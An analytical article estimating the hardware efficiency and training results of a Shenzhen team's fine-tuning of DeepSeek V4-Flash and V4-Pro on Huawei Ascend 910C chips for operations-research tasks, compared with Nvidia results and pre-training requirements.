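A second estimate starts from the 27-second step that the Phoenix news site reported in June. At 873 tokens per second, a chip would process about 23,600 tokens in that time. Each step the team profiled covered 1,024 sequences. *SLAI T-Rex* doesn't give their length for V4-Pro, but the team tested one of the model's kernels on 8,192 tokens, the same length it used to fine-tune V4-Flash. If V4-Pro's sequences were that long, each step covered 8.4 million tokens, which only about 356 chips would be needed to process in 27 seconds. For a thousand chips to run at this rate, the sequences would have to average about 23,000 tokens.

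The kernel timings in the profile allow a more direct count:

- The kernel that multiplies matrices in the experts took 2.59 milliseconds on average, and the matrix units were multiplying for 86.8% of that time. At a peak of 353 to 375 TFLOPS, a die would do about 0.8 trillion operations in one run.
- A token's forward pass through one expert takes 132 million operations, spread over two runs of the kernel. Each run therefore handled about 12,000 to 12,800 visits by tokens to experts.
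- Each token visits six experts, so each die was handling about 2,000 to 2,130 tokens at a time.

That range includes 2,048, a quarter of 8,192, which is consistent with splitting each sequence among four dies. With eight pipeline stages and 32 sequences in progress at once, the total is 4 × 8 × 32 = 1,024 dies, or 512 chips.

This is good evidence that the "thousand-card" cluster had about a thousand dies, and so half as many chips as Tom's Hardware and the South China Morning Post reported. It isn't conclusive, because the team could have profiled the model on part of a larger cluster, or could have used 4,096-token sequences and a two-way split, which would give 512 dies.

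### Why 34.22% may be a generous count

If 512 chips processed 8.4 million tokens in 27 seconds, they handled about 311,000 tokens per second, or 607 per chip. Each chip therefore performed 178 trillion useful operations per second, or 24% of a 750 TFLOPS peak and 25% of a 706 TFLOPS peak. The percentage doesn't depend on the assumed sequence length, because shorter sequences would imply proportionally fewer dies.

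The team's 34.22% is about 1.4 times what the usual formula gives for the reported 27-second step. The baseline has the same gap, since the formula gives 8 to 9% for its step of roughly 80 seconds and the team reports 11.67%. It therefore seems likely that the team counted more arithmetic per token than the formula does, though a step faster than 27 seconds could also explain some of the gap in the 34.22% figure.

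One candidate is recomputation, which probably added about a third to the arithmetic. Counting it would raise the figure from 24–25% to about 32–34%, though engineers normally call that hardware FLOPs utilization, not MFU.

The other candidate is attention, which teams count in very different ways. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI hardware and software, counts comparisons between each token and every other token in the sequence. For V4-Pro at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, this would add about 393 billion operations per token to the original 294 billion, although V4-Pro's sparse attention avoids most of that work. *HyperParallel-FSDP* counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, which would roughly halve the added operations.

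Neither explanation affects the 2.93-fold gain, provided the team counted both systems the same way. The throughput is less certain, but it was probably between 600 and 870 tokens per second per chip, and the step time suggests it was nearer 600. At the lower rate, 1,500 steps would cover about 13 billion tokens, roughly a third of what a thousand full chips would have processed at the MFU reported in June.

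### Why the baseline matters

The 2.93-fold gain is relative to an open-source recipe for Ascend chips, not to Nvidia hardware. If the recipe had reached 20% instead of 11.67%, the same final system would have been only 1.7 times as efficient as the recipe.

Large gains from tuning are common on Nvidia chips too. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that unoptimized traffic between experts can take up to 60% of the training time for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. Low initial efficiency on a new mixture-of-experts model is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the chip.

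### Published results on Nvidia chips

The Megatron Core paper also has the most useful figures for comparison. Nvidia's engineers measured training speed for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion. They reported operations per second instead of MFU, so the table below gives their results as shares of each chip's BF16 peak. One column uses Nvidia's count of operations, and the other assumes six operations per active parameter.

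| Chip and model | Number format | Tokens per second per chip | Share of BF16 peak, developers' count | Share of BF16 peak, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BF16 | about 600 to 870 | 34% | 24 to 34% |
| H100, Qwen3-235B | BF16 | 2,132 | 32% | 28% |
| H100, DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 1,412 | 37% | 32% |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3 | BF16 | 3,298 | 34% | 29% |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3 | MXFP8 | 4,020 | 42% | 36% |
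| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | MXFP8 | 4,730 | 49% | 42% |

In the BF16 rows, which are the fairest comparison, the Shenzhen team used its chips about as well as Nvidia's engineers used theirs. This is a good result for a team working with less mature software on a model only weeks old.

The FP8 and MXFP8 rows look better partly because their utilization is measured against the BF16 peak, even though those runs do much of their arithmetic in 8-bit formats, which have twice that peak speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the H100's 37% would be about 19%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also uses the BF16 peak for 8-bit runs, so that all its results share one scale, and notes that the figures are not utilization of the 8-bit peak. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point format, so the Shenzhen team couldn't use one to speed up the training.

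Other differences favor Nvidia. Its engineers forced the router to give every expert the same amount of work, which removes the delays that uneven routing causes in real training. They also used sequences of 4,096 tokens and reported the best settings they found. V4-Pro was probably harder to run efficiently than DeepSeek-V3 because it has sparse attention and four streams, which V3 lacks.

MFU can be much lower in real training runs than in benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300 once the run had settled, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. These figures exclude attention and recomputation, which makes them lower than they would otherwise be. The Shenzhen figure may be a best value and may include some of those operations, so it is doubtful that the Shenzhen team used its hardware much more efficiently than the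 Beam developers did.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%. Few of the results above meet that target, and the ones that do came from runs that used 8-bit arithmetic. The closest comparison on Ascend hardware is Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, for which the company reported an MFU of 30% in 2025.

### Speed per chip

Multiplying tokens per second by operations per token gives a rough comparison of the speed of chips training different models. By the simple formula, the H100 did 281 trillion useful operations per second on Qwen3 and 313 trillion on DeepSeek-V3. The 910C did 178 to 257 trillion on V4-Pro, which is 57 to 91% of the H100's speed and about a quarter to a third of the GB200's 732 trillion in BF16.

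These ratios are broadly what one would expect from the hardware. The chips' specifications are listed below, with the H100's peak speed and memory bandwidth taken from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication on Ascend chips.

| Chip | BF16 peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 706 to 750 TFLOPS | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 TFLOPS | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
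| Nvidia GB200, per chip | about 2,500 TFLOPS | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 TFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The 910C has 71 to 76% of the H100's peak speed, but almost the same bandwidth and 60% more memory. It should come closest to the H100 on kernels that mostly move data, and these took up much of V4-Pro's training time. The extra memory also helps because a model can be split into fewer pipeline stages. On the H100, which has 80 GB, Nvidia's engineers had to split DeepSeek-V3 into twice as many stages as on the GB200.

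The 910C compares better with the H100 than with Nvidia's newer GB200, though. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, whereas Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the 910C as Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025. By then, Nvidia was selling the GB200, which has more than three times the 910C's peak speed and two and a half times its bandwidth.

People often describe the 910C as having 60% of an H100's performance. The figure dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek's researchers tested the chip on inference. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that hand-tuned kernels could improve the result (*DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*). A few months later, it covered Zuo and colleagues' finding that a CloudMatrix384 could outpace systems built on the H800 and H100 when running DeepSeek-R1. The 60% figure was therefore an early result even for inference,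 and it did not measure training. It falls within the 57 to 91% range estimated here only by coincidence.

### Power and cost

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is probably much less energy-efficient than Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts, including its processors and network, while the Nvidia rack draws about 145. At peak speed, the Nvidia rack would do about 2.4 times as much BF16 arithmetic per watt. The ratio would be the same in training if both systems ran at the same MFU and drew that much power.

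The Shenzhen team published no measurement of electricity use, and its MFU doesn't show how much electricity the training used. Chips that spend their time moving data can still draw power while their MFU falls.

The cost per token is also unknown. To calculate it, an outsider would need the price of buying or renting the chips, the price of electricity, and the actual throughput. A developer with cheap power and no access to Nvidia's best chips might still find the 910C worthwhile at less than half their performance per watt.

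## What the training taught the model

The team trained both DeepSeek models for operations research (OR), a field it considered important to industry but neglected by AI developers. OR also suits an experiment because a computer can check most of the answers. A user describes a practical decision in words, and the model writes a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the best solution to a mathematical problem. Gurobi does the calculating, so the model only has to state the problem correctly, though it can easily make small mistakes in doing so.

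### From words to a program

*SLAI T-Rex* includes a test question about a store that pays its senior workers $500 a week and its young adults $750. The store needs at least 50 workers, at least 10 of them young adults, and at least one young adult for every three seniors. The task is to make the weekly wage bill as small as possible while keeping it below $30,000.

With *x* seniors and *y* young adults, the problem is

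minimize 500*x* + 750*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≥ 50, *y* ≥ 10, 3*y* ≥ *x* and 500*x* + 750*y* ≤ 30,000.

The original V4-Flash wrote all of this correctly in Python. But it declared *x* and *y* as continuous variables, which can take fractional values, so Gurobi returned the cheapest fractional answer: 37.5 seniors and 12.5 young adults, for $28,125. The store has to hire whole people, so the right answer is 37 seniors and 13 young adults, for $28,250. The program ran without an error and its answer was off by less than half a percent, so a manager could easily miss the mistake. V4-Flash made the same mistake when the team put five solved examples in the prompt, and again when it had sixteen attempts.

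### The four tests

For three of its four tests, the team ran the program the model wrote and compared the result with a reference value. *ConstraintBench* (2026), another OR benchmark, calls this the common method in the field. The fourth test, B4O-ORGEval, compares the mathematical model with a reference model.

| Test | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 289 | The program returns the reference value |
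| OptiBench | 600 | The program returns the reference value |
| B4O-Feasible | 344 | The program loads its data, runs and returns the reference value |
| B4O-ORGEval | 394 | The model has the same structure as the reference model |

The sizes follow from the team's scores and failure totals, which fit these numbers exactly. NL4OPT is the oldest test, and *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) notes that most of its problems are simple. *SLAI T-Rex* is inconsistent about how B4O-Feasible is scored. One passage requires only that the program run and find a feasible solution, but the team counted a water-distribution program as a failure because it returned 265.58 instead of 531.15, so the value seems to matter. The team blames the model's treatment of evaporation, but the first number is half the second after rounding, which looks more like a double count in one of the two calculations.

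B4O-ORGEval instead compares two models as graphs, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026). Each variable and each constraint becomes a point, and a line joins each variable to every constraint it appears in. The Weisfeiler-Lehman test gives each point a label, then repeatedly updates it based on the labels of neighboring points. If the two graphs end up with different sets of labels, the models differ.

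This is harder than reaching the right value, because a wrong model can still give the right answer. Suppose the store's program left out the $30,000 limit. It would still return $28,250, because the cheapest staffing is within the limit. It would pass a test that only compares values, but ORGEval would catch the missing constraint. If wages later rose, the program could recommend staffing the store can't afford.

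ORGEval can also fail a sound optimization model because its form differs from the reference. In one of the team's examples, a problem about blending drugs, V4-Flash scored zero even though its program ran and had the right number of variables, because the number of constraints differed. A higher ORGEval score may therefore mean that the language model makes fewer mistakes, or that it has learned the conventions of the people who wrote the reference models.

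Before training, V4-Flash failed 661 of the 1,627 problems on a single attempt without examples. The team attributed 199 of these failures mainly to format or code errors. For example, the model wrapped its code in formatting marks that Python couldn't read, or looked up a nurse's shift by name in a list that accepted only numbers. With five solved examples in the prompt, format and code failures fell to 59. The remaining errors were more often mathematical. The team concluded that the model needed both fine-tuning, to fix its habits, and continued pre-training, to improve its knowledge of OR.

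### Documents that the solver had checked

For continued pre-training (CPT), the team built a program that produces OR documents in four steps:

1. A generator creates an optimization problem in mathematical form, and Gurobi solves it.
2. A language model rewrites the problem as a business story without revealing the answer.
3. A language model that sees only the story reconstructs the mathematics and writes a Gurobi program.
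4. The software runs that program and keeps the document only if the result matches the answer from step 1.

The generators cover eleven families of problem, including scheduling, routing, network flow and investment portfolios. In the team's hand-made example, an operator chooses which of three sites to open and which customers each should serve. The team gives the lowest cost as 590, though its figures allow a plan costing 585 that opens a different pair of sites. A program that omits the cost of opening a site returns 315, and one that omits the sites' limited capacity returns 565. Gurobi labels both results optimal because each is the best solution to the problem as programmed. Comparing them with the right answer reveals both errors, but would miss an omitted constraint that doesn't change the answer, like the store's wage limit. The team therefore also checks that each document has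 the parts its kind of problem requires.

The team combined these documents with research papers, Gurobi's own examples and existing collections of OR problems, for a pool of about 100,000 items. One of the collections, OptiBench, is also one of the four tests. The team describes removing duplicates but doesn't mention removing test questions. If any remained, they helped little, because both models improved least on OptiBench.

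CPT also included general text, code and mathematics. When the team trained on OR documents alone, V4-Flash's scores on general tests fell by 10 to 15 points, and it did slightly worse on OR too.

### Why 50,000 examples did no better than 10,000

V4-Flash wrote its own examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It started from existing problems, changed the industries, numbers and constraints to make new ones, and wrote the answers. Software rejected any problems that were too similar to the test questions, and the rest became starting points for the next round. The table below compares the three sets the team made this way and the cleaned version of the middle one. Scores are percentages for a single attempt, and the averages weight each test equally.

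| Examples used for SFT | NL4OPT | OptiBench | B4O-Feasible | B4O-ORGEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.08 | 63.33 | 60.47 | 34.26 | 60.54 |
| 3,000 | 80.62 | 60.66 | 64.51 | 43.65 | 62.36 |
| 10,000 | 81.66 | 62.67 | 65.07 | 47.21 | 64.15 |
| 50,000 | 82.01 | 58.68 | 64.97 | 45.94 | 62.90 |
| 8,881 after cleaning | 86.93 | 64.17 | 65.93 | 48.73 | 66.44 |

All three uncleaned sets improved the B4O scores, where format matters most, but made the model worse at NL4OPT and OptiBench. The team attributes the poor result with 50,000 examples to the model learning from its own mistakes. If V4-Flash tends to treat workers as divisible, some of its examples will contain that error, and training on them reinforces it. Each round also builds on the last, so errors can accumulate.

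This is plausible, but longer training may have done some of the damage, since the run with 50,000 examples lasted 800 steps and the later runs with the cleaned set lasted 220. Most of the loss was also in one test, OptiBench, where the model solved 24 fewer problems than after the run on 10,000 examples. It solved 5 fewer ORGEval problems, and the other two scores barely changed. The team never cleaned the larger set, so 50,000 clean examples might still beat 8,881.

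An AI tool repaired the answer in each of the 10,000 examples and added a short checklist to the answer's reasoning. The checklist covers which variables must be whole numbers, whether to minimize or maximize, which constraints apply and how to express them in Gurobi. A separate AI reviewer then rejected 826 examples, and running the programs eliminated another 293. In one transport problem, the reviewer caught an error that the repair tool had made while reporting 95% confidence: it had changed a cost from 2 to 3 in the explanation but not in the code.

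The checklist seems to have helped more than the repairs. A version with repairs but no checklist averaged 64.98%, less than a point above the uncleaned set. Adding the checklist raised the average by another 1.5 points. Neither version taught the model to handle nonlinear formulas, and errors with them on OptiBench rose from 49 to 56.

### V4-Flash without examples, and with them

The team's best experiment compares two versions of V4-Flash, one trained with SFT alone and one with CPT before SFT. Both used the same cleaned examples, learning rate and number of steps (220 steps of 128 examples, or about three passes through the set).

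| Test | Original | SFT | CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 84.08 | 86.93 | 89.52 |
| OptiBench | 63.33 | 64.17 | 67.12 |
| B4O-Feasible | 60.47 | 65.93 | 71.22 |
| B4O-ORGEval | 34.26 | 48.73 | 59.39 |
| Average | 60.54 | 66.44 | 71.81 |

On ORGEval, the model solved 135 problems before training, 192 after SFT, and 234 after both CPT and SFT, a gain far too large to be chance. The two trained versions had the same SFT, but the one with CPT had more training in total, and the team didn't test whether the same amount of extra SFT would have worked as well.

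It is less clear what the model learned, because the gain depends heavily on how the questions are asked. The next table shows the average over the four tests in three settings. When the model gets four attempts, a problem counts as solved if any answer is right.

| Setting | Original | SFT | CPT and SFT | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no examples | 60.54 | 66.44 | 71.81 | 11.27 |
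| Four attempts, no examples | 70.05 | 72.23 | 78.92 | 8.87 |
| One attempt, five examples in the prompt | 76.00 | 77.80 | 79.21 | 3.21 |

With five solved examples in the prompt, the original V4-Flash averages 76%, which is higher than the trained model's average without them. On B4O-Feasible, it also beats the trained model when both have the examples, by 78.20% to 74.78%. A user could therefore get most of the headline gain by adding examples to the prompt. The examples also shrink the advantage of CPT over SFT alone from 5.4 points to 1.4, which weakens the team's view that CPT supplied knowledge the model lacked.

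With examples, the trained model still scores higher than the original on ORGEval, at 84.52% compared with 71.57%. A model that needs no examples is also easier to use, particularly for someone without five solved problems of the right kind.

An older result also suggests that the original score was low because of format. In *ORGEval* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.82%, and only about 2% of its programs failed to compile. In the Shenzhen team's test, the newer V4-Flash scored 34.26%, and about 21% of its programs failed before the structural comparison. The prompts probably differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but V4-Flash is unlikely to be that much worse at OR than V3, a model from 2024. After training, V4-Flash scored 59.39%, less than five points above V3.

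### V4-Pro gained less from CPT

V4-Pro's average score rose from 70.16% to 76.74% with SFT alone, and to 77.33% with both CPT and SFT. The model had four attempts, so the table below compares these results with V4-Flash's four-attempt scores rather than its single-attempt score of 71.81%.

| Test | Flash, original | Flash, CPT and SFT | Pro, original | Pro, SFT | Pro, CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
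| NL4OPT | 91.35 | 93.15 | 86.51 | 89.97 | 92.04 |
| OptiBench | 72.50 | 72.83 | 70.00 | 69.50 | 70.17 |
| B4O-Feasible | 66.86 | 82.41 | 80.23 | 86.04 | 85.17 |
| B4O-ORGEval | 49.49 | 67.28 | 43.91 | 61.43 | 61.93 |
| Average | 70.05 | 78.92 | 70.16 | 76.74 | 77.33 |

On equal terms, the trained V4-Flash beats the trained V4-Pro on three of the four tests and on average, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters. Before this training, the two models scored about the same. For these tests, there was little reason to train the larger model, and doing so was mainly useful as a test of the training system. These results don't mean that V4-Flash is stronger in general.

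CPT added only 0.59 points to V4-Pro's average, compared with 6.69 for V4-Flash in the same setting. After CPT, V4-Pro solved six more problems on NL4OPT, four more on OptiBench and two more on ORGEval, but three fewer on B4O-Feasible. The net gain was nine problems out of 1,627, and repeating the test could easily change the total by that much. V4-Pro, the larger model, may already have learned most of what the documents contained. Its CPT may also have been shorter or less well tuned, since the team developed the method on V4-Flash and doesn't present the Pro comparison as a matched experiment.

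SFT made the clearer difference. V4-Pro solved 69 more ORGEval problems after it, an increase of 17.5 points. The June account on 凤凰网科技 reported a smaller rise for the first run, "more than 5 percentage points", which is further evidence that the July scores come from a second run.

### The competition

*SLAI T-Rex* compares the trained V4-Flash with five models from other developers. Each model had one attempt and no examples. The trained model came first with 71.81%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini (67.83%) and Google's Gemini-3-Flash (66.82%). Three large Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GLM-5.2, scored between 56% and 65%.

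The American entries were small or fast versions, not their makers' strongest models, and no Anthropic model was included. The trained V4-Flash's lead comes entirely from ORGEval. On the other three tests, it averages 75.95% and GPT-5.4-Mini averages 75.97%. None of the rivals had been trained on the format, and the original V4-Flash would have beaten them all with five examples in its prompt. The comparison shows that specialized training can make a mid-sized model outperform general ones on a narrow task, which is useful to a company with such a task.

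*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), the team's follow-up report from November, tests stronger models. GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini-4-Argon score 83 to 89% on NL4OPT and 85 to 91% on OptiBench. The team used corrected versions of these tests because the originals contain contradictory questions and wrong reference answers. The corrected OptiBench has 403 problems, about a third fewer than the version from July. Faulty questions may be one reason why no model in the July comparison reached 70% on OptiBench.

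On Bench4Opt, the source of both B4O tests, the three newer models score only 60 to 61%. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 73.84% on B4O-Feasible in July, and OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be worse. The prompts or scoring rules must have changed, so readers can't use the November figures to rank the July models.

### Other abilities

Training on a narrow subject can damage a model's other skills, but V4-Flash mostly kept them. After CPT and SFT, it gained 0.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. It lost 1.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro and 1.7 on MATH. The changes were small, but both losses were on tests that require more reasoning.

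The team reports mostly different tests for V4-Pro. The most striking gains were on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, where the score rose from 83.33% to 90% on the 2024 questions and from 70% to 86.67% on the 2025 questions. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the model solved two more from 2024 and five more from 2025. These gains are encouraging, but seven more correct answers are too few to show that OR training improves mathematical ability in general.

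LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 55% to 72% with SFT alone, but only to 67% with both CPT and SFT. SFT may have helped by teaching the model to return clean code. HumanEval, an easier programming test, stayed at 100%, and CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, fell by 0.76 points. There are no MATH or MMLU-Pro scores for V4-Pro, so it isn't possible to check whether the larger model had the same small losses.

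### No reinforcement learning

In the longer Chinese text in 证券时报, the June claim that the model would learn to reflect and adjust is part of the one-way-road metaphor, in which training adds flyovers and feedback loops. The metaphor is acceptable as a description of the backward pass, but read literally it suggests that the model tries something, sees the result and changes its approach. The article also explains post-training as SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adds to the confusion. The Shenzhen team used no reinforcement learning on V4-Pro, and *SLAI T-Rex* lists it as future work.

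In SFT, the software adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −(1 ÷ *T*) × the sum of log *p*(*yₜ*) over the *T* tokens of the answer,

where *p*(*yₜ*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after seeing the question and the earlier part of the answer. The answer is fixed in advance. The model doesn't write its own program during training, and nothing in the formula depends on whether a program runs. The solver did its checking earlier, when the team prepared the data. The closest thing to reflection is the checklist in the cleaned examples, which teaches the model to write down whether workers must be whole numbers before it starts coding.

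The team later tried reinforcement learning on a different model. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* starts from V4-Flash-0731, the official release that replaced the preview. According to FriendliAI's model page, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, this version outperforms the preview of V4-Pro on the benchmarks it lists. During training, the model wrote about eight programs to answer each problem, and software ran them. A program earned 1 point for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 or 0.15 points if it failed. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

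On 93 difficult problems, the model's accuracy fell from 26.88% to 18.82% after a short round of SFT, then rose to 35.89% after reinforcement learning. A separate run using only reinforcement learning reached 33.87%. The team wrote or adapted these problems and kept only those that had been failed by at least one of three earlier models, which included the starting model. On the full set of 131, accuracy rose from 38.26% to 50.86%, compared with 45.04% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 44.27% for Claude Opus 5.5. The November model didn't use the CPT version of V4-Flash from July.

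## Whether the result carries over to pre-training

The Shenzhen team processed far too little text to show that Ascend chips can pre-train a frontier model, but its run does show that the chips can perform every calculation in a training step. The remaining evidence comes from three other runs. DeepSeek reportedly gave up one in 2025, and Huawei and the delivery company Meituan say they pre-trained large models on Chinese chips in the other two.

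### The gap in tokens and time

| Run | Tokens | Pre-training of V4-Pro, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, fine-tuning on the cleaned examples | at most 231 million | about 140,000 |
| V4-Flash, stability run | at most 839 million | about 39,000 |
| V4-Pro, June run | 13 to 36 billion (estimate) | about 900 to 2,600 |
| V4-Pro, DeepSeek's pre-training | 33 trillion | 1 |

The 231 million tokens are 220 steps of 128 sequences with 8,192 tokens each. Both V4-Flash figures are upper limits, because a short example doesn't fill its sequence. The figure for the June run is a range because the number of chips and the length of the texts are uncertain.

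For V4-Flash, the gap is even wider when measured in arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 13 billion active parameters for that model, so each token takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as it does with V4-Pro. Pre-training V4-Pro took more than half a million times as much arithmetic as the fine-tuning run in the table.

A thousand 910C chips would take about 14 months to process 33 trillion tokens at the higher estimate of about 875,000 tokens per second, and about 21 months at the lower estimate of about 607,000. If the team had 512 chips, as its profile suggests, its cluster would have needed more than three years. These are all estimates, and they assume no breakdowns.

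A developer would use more chips, so the total number of chip-hours matters more. V4-Pro's pre-training would need between 10 and 15 million chip-hours on the 910C. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much arithmetic, which would require roughly 8 million H800 chip-hours at the same efficiency. The 910C would therefore need 1.3 to 1.8 times as many chip-hours as the H800, a real disadvantage but not enough to rule the chip out.

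### What carries over

Continued pre-training, which the Shenzhen team did, uses the same calculation as pre-training, whether the weights start out random or have already been trained on 33 trillion tokens. The way the team divided the model among the dies, and most of its faster kernels, would therefore be useful to anyone pre-training V4-Pro on the same machines.

The optimizer would need more work. The Shenzhen team used AdamW, while DeepSeek pre-trained most of V4's weights with a newer optimizer called Muon. AdamW treats every weight separately, so the software can cut a matrix anywhere and update the pieces on different dies. Muon updates each matrix as a whole. It keeps a running total of past gradients, *M*, and repeatedly replaces it with

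*aM* + *b*(*MM*ᵀ)*M* + *c*(*MM*ᵀ)²*M*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. DeepSeek does this ten times per update, which evens out the matrix so that no direction of change dominates the others. A die needs the complete matrix for this calculation, so DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for sharing out whole matrices among processors. The Shenzhen team's method of copying the optimizer's numbers from host memory in chunks would need a similar change.

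Muon would also have advantages on Ascend. It stores one running total per weight instead of the two averages AdamW stores, which would cut training memory from 16 bytes per parameter to about 12. Its extra arithmetic is almost all matrix multiplication, which the chip does well.

Long texts are a bigger problem. DeepSeek trained V4 to handle a million tokens at once, and to do so it split single texts among many processors. The Shenzhen team's tuned attention kernel takes a shortcut by reading every compressed entry, which would be unworkable at that length.

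### What a short run can't test

A run of half a day reveals little about hardware faults. Suppose that a cluster suffers one fault per *H* chip-hours on average. If faults occur independently, the chance that *N* chips run for *t* hours without one is

e^(−*Nt* ÷ *H*).

If *H* were 50,000, an invented figure, a thousand chips would have about an 80% chance of completing 1,500 steps of 27 seconds without a fault. The same chips would have 200 to 300 faults while pre-training V4-Pro, and a cluster of 50,000 chips would have one every hour. The June run could therefore be free of faults even at a fault rate that would make pre-training impossible without fast, automatic recovery. *SLAI T-Rex* does not cover recovery.

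Some faults don't stop the run. A damaged chip can return a wrong but valid number, so no NaN appears, and the error spreads to every copy of the weights at the next update. Engineers then see only a strange loss curve, perhaps days later, and have to work out whether the data, the model or a chip caused it. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek wrote kernels that always give exactly the same result for the same input, so engineers can rerun a suspicious step and check whether the result changes.

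The start of pre-training is also harder on the software than anything the Shenzhen team attempted. The weights are random, the router has not yet learned to spread tokens sensibly among the experts, and developers normally use learning rates far above the 0.000005 the team used to fine-tune V4-Flash. The team started with a model that had already been through this stage and that included the limits on extreme values DeepSeek had added to get it through.

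Efficiency would probably also fall on a bigger cluster. Developers can't enlarge the batch in proportion to the number of chips, because beyond a certain size a larger batch barely increases what the model learns per step. Each copy of the model then gets fewer sequences, so its pipeline sits idle for more of each step.

### The failed training of R2

The main evidence against Ascend is DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on its chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, 14 August 2025) cites three people familiar with the matter. They said that the Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend chips after it released R1 in January, and that the technical problems that followed were the main reason for R2's delay.

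SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a point-by-point summary of the article, adds that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May. It also lists poor stability, slow connections and inferior software as weaknesses. Tom's Hardware presents these as DeepSeek's own explanation for the failure, but in the summary they read as a general description of Huawei's chips. The cause of the failure may have been more specific.

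It is also unclear whether R2's failed training run was pre-training. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a model it had already pre-trained. If it planned R2 in the same way, the failed run was post-training. The Shenzhen result would then be more directly relevant to that failure, but the comparison would still be partial because the team didn't use reinforcement learning on V4-Pro.

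The Shenzhen run addresses the three weaknesses to different degrees. The connections were good, at least inside a supernode. The software was poor at first, and the team needed a month, Huawei's help and many new kernels to make it reasonably fast. Stability remains almost untested.

### Which chips pre-trained V4

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have named the chips it used to pre-train V4. Many web pages state that it used only Ascend chips, but the V4 technical report doesn't support this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a section on computing clusters, while the V4 report's table of contents lists none, so the company became less open about its hardware between the two models.

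The report names Ascend among the platforms on which DeepSeek verified its scheme for spreading experts, but it gives speedups for inference and for generating answers during reinforcement learning, not for pre-training.

Other details point to Nvidia. DeepSeek built V4's training framework on the one it had developed for V3, which it trained on H800s. It checked that new kernels matched handwritten CUDA versions bit for bit. The strongest evidence comes from the backward pass of sparse attention, a step that happens only in training. To make this step repeatable, DeepSeek gave each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, one of the processing blocks in an Nvidia chip) its own buffer for adding up gradients.

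DeepSeek therefore almost certainly did some of V4's training on Nvidia chips, and probably most of it, as ChinaTalk's April article also concluded. Ascend chips may still have played a smaller role. Huawei told Reuters that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, but there is no public figure for how much. Either way, V4 doesn't prove that Ascend chips can pre-train a frontier model.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

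Huawei had published stronger evidence a year before the Shenzhen announcement. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by the company's model team, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second at an MFU of 30.0%. An earlier version of the system, on about 4,000 NPUs, processed 0.61 million tokens per second at 18.9%. At the higher speed, the cluster could have processed 13 billion tokens, the lower estimate for the June run, in about two and a half hours.

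These NPUs were from the 910B generation, which came before the 910C. Their connections between servers were much slower than those inside a server, and much of the paper is about coping with that. The software gathers data between servers, then exchanges it within them, so the slow links carry less traffic. It also recomputes only selected intermediate results, moves others to host memory, and shifts experts between processors when it predicts that some will be overloaded. The team split matrices among eight NPUs and layers among sixteen pipeline stages. On the CloudMatrix384, the Shenzhen team could fit a model more than twice as large by splitting matrices between two NPUs and layers among eight stages.

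Huawei could also choose its model's design, whereas the Shenzhen team had to work with V4-Pro's sparse attention and four streams. Huawei's engineers wrote a simulator of the hardware and used it to compare about 10,000 possible designs before settling on one with 61 layers. An otherwise identical design with 66 layers would have trained nearly 15% more slowly. The simulator predicted that a training step of the final model would take 15.5 seconds, and it actually took 17.2. In this respect pre-training is easier than post-training, since a developer starting from scratch can avoid operations that a chip handles badly.

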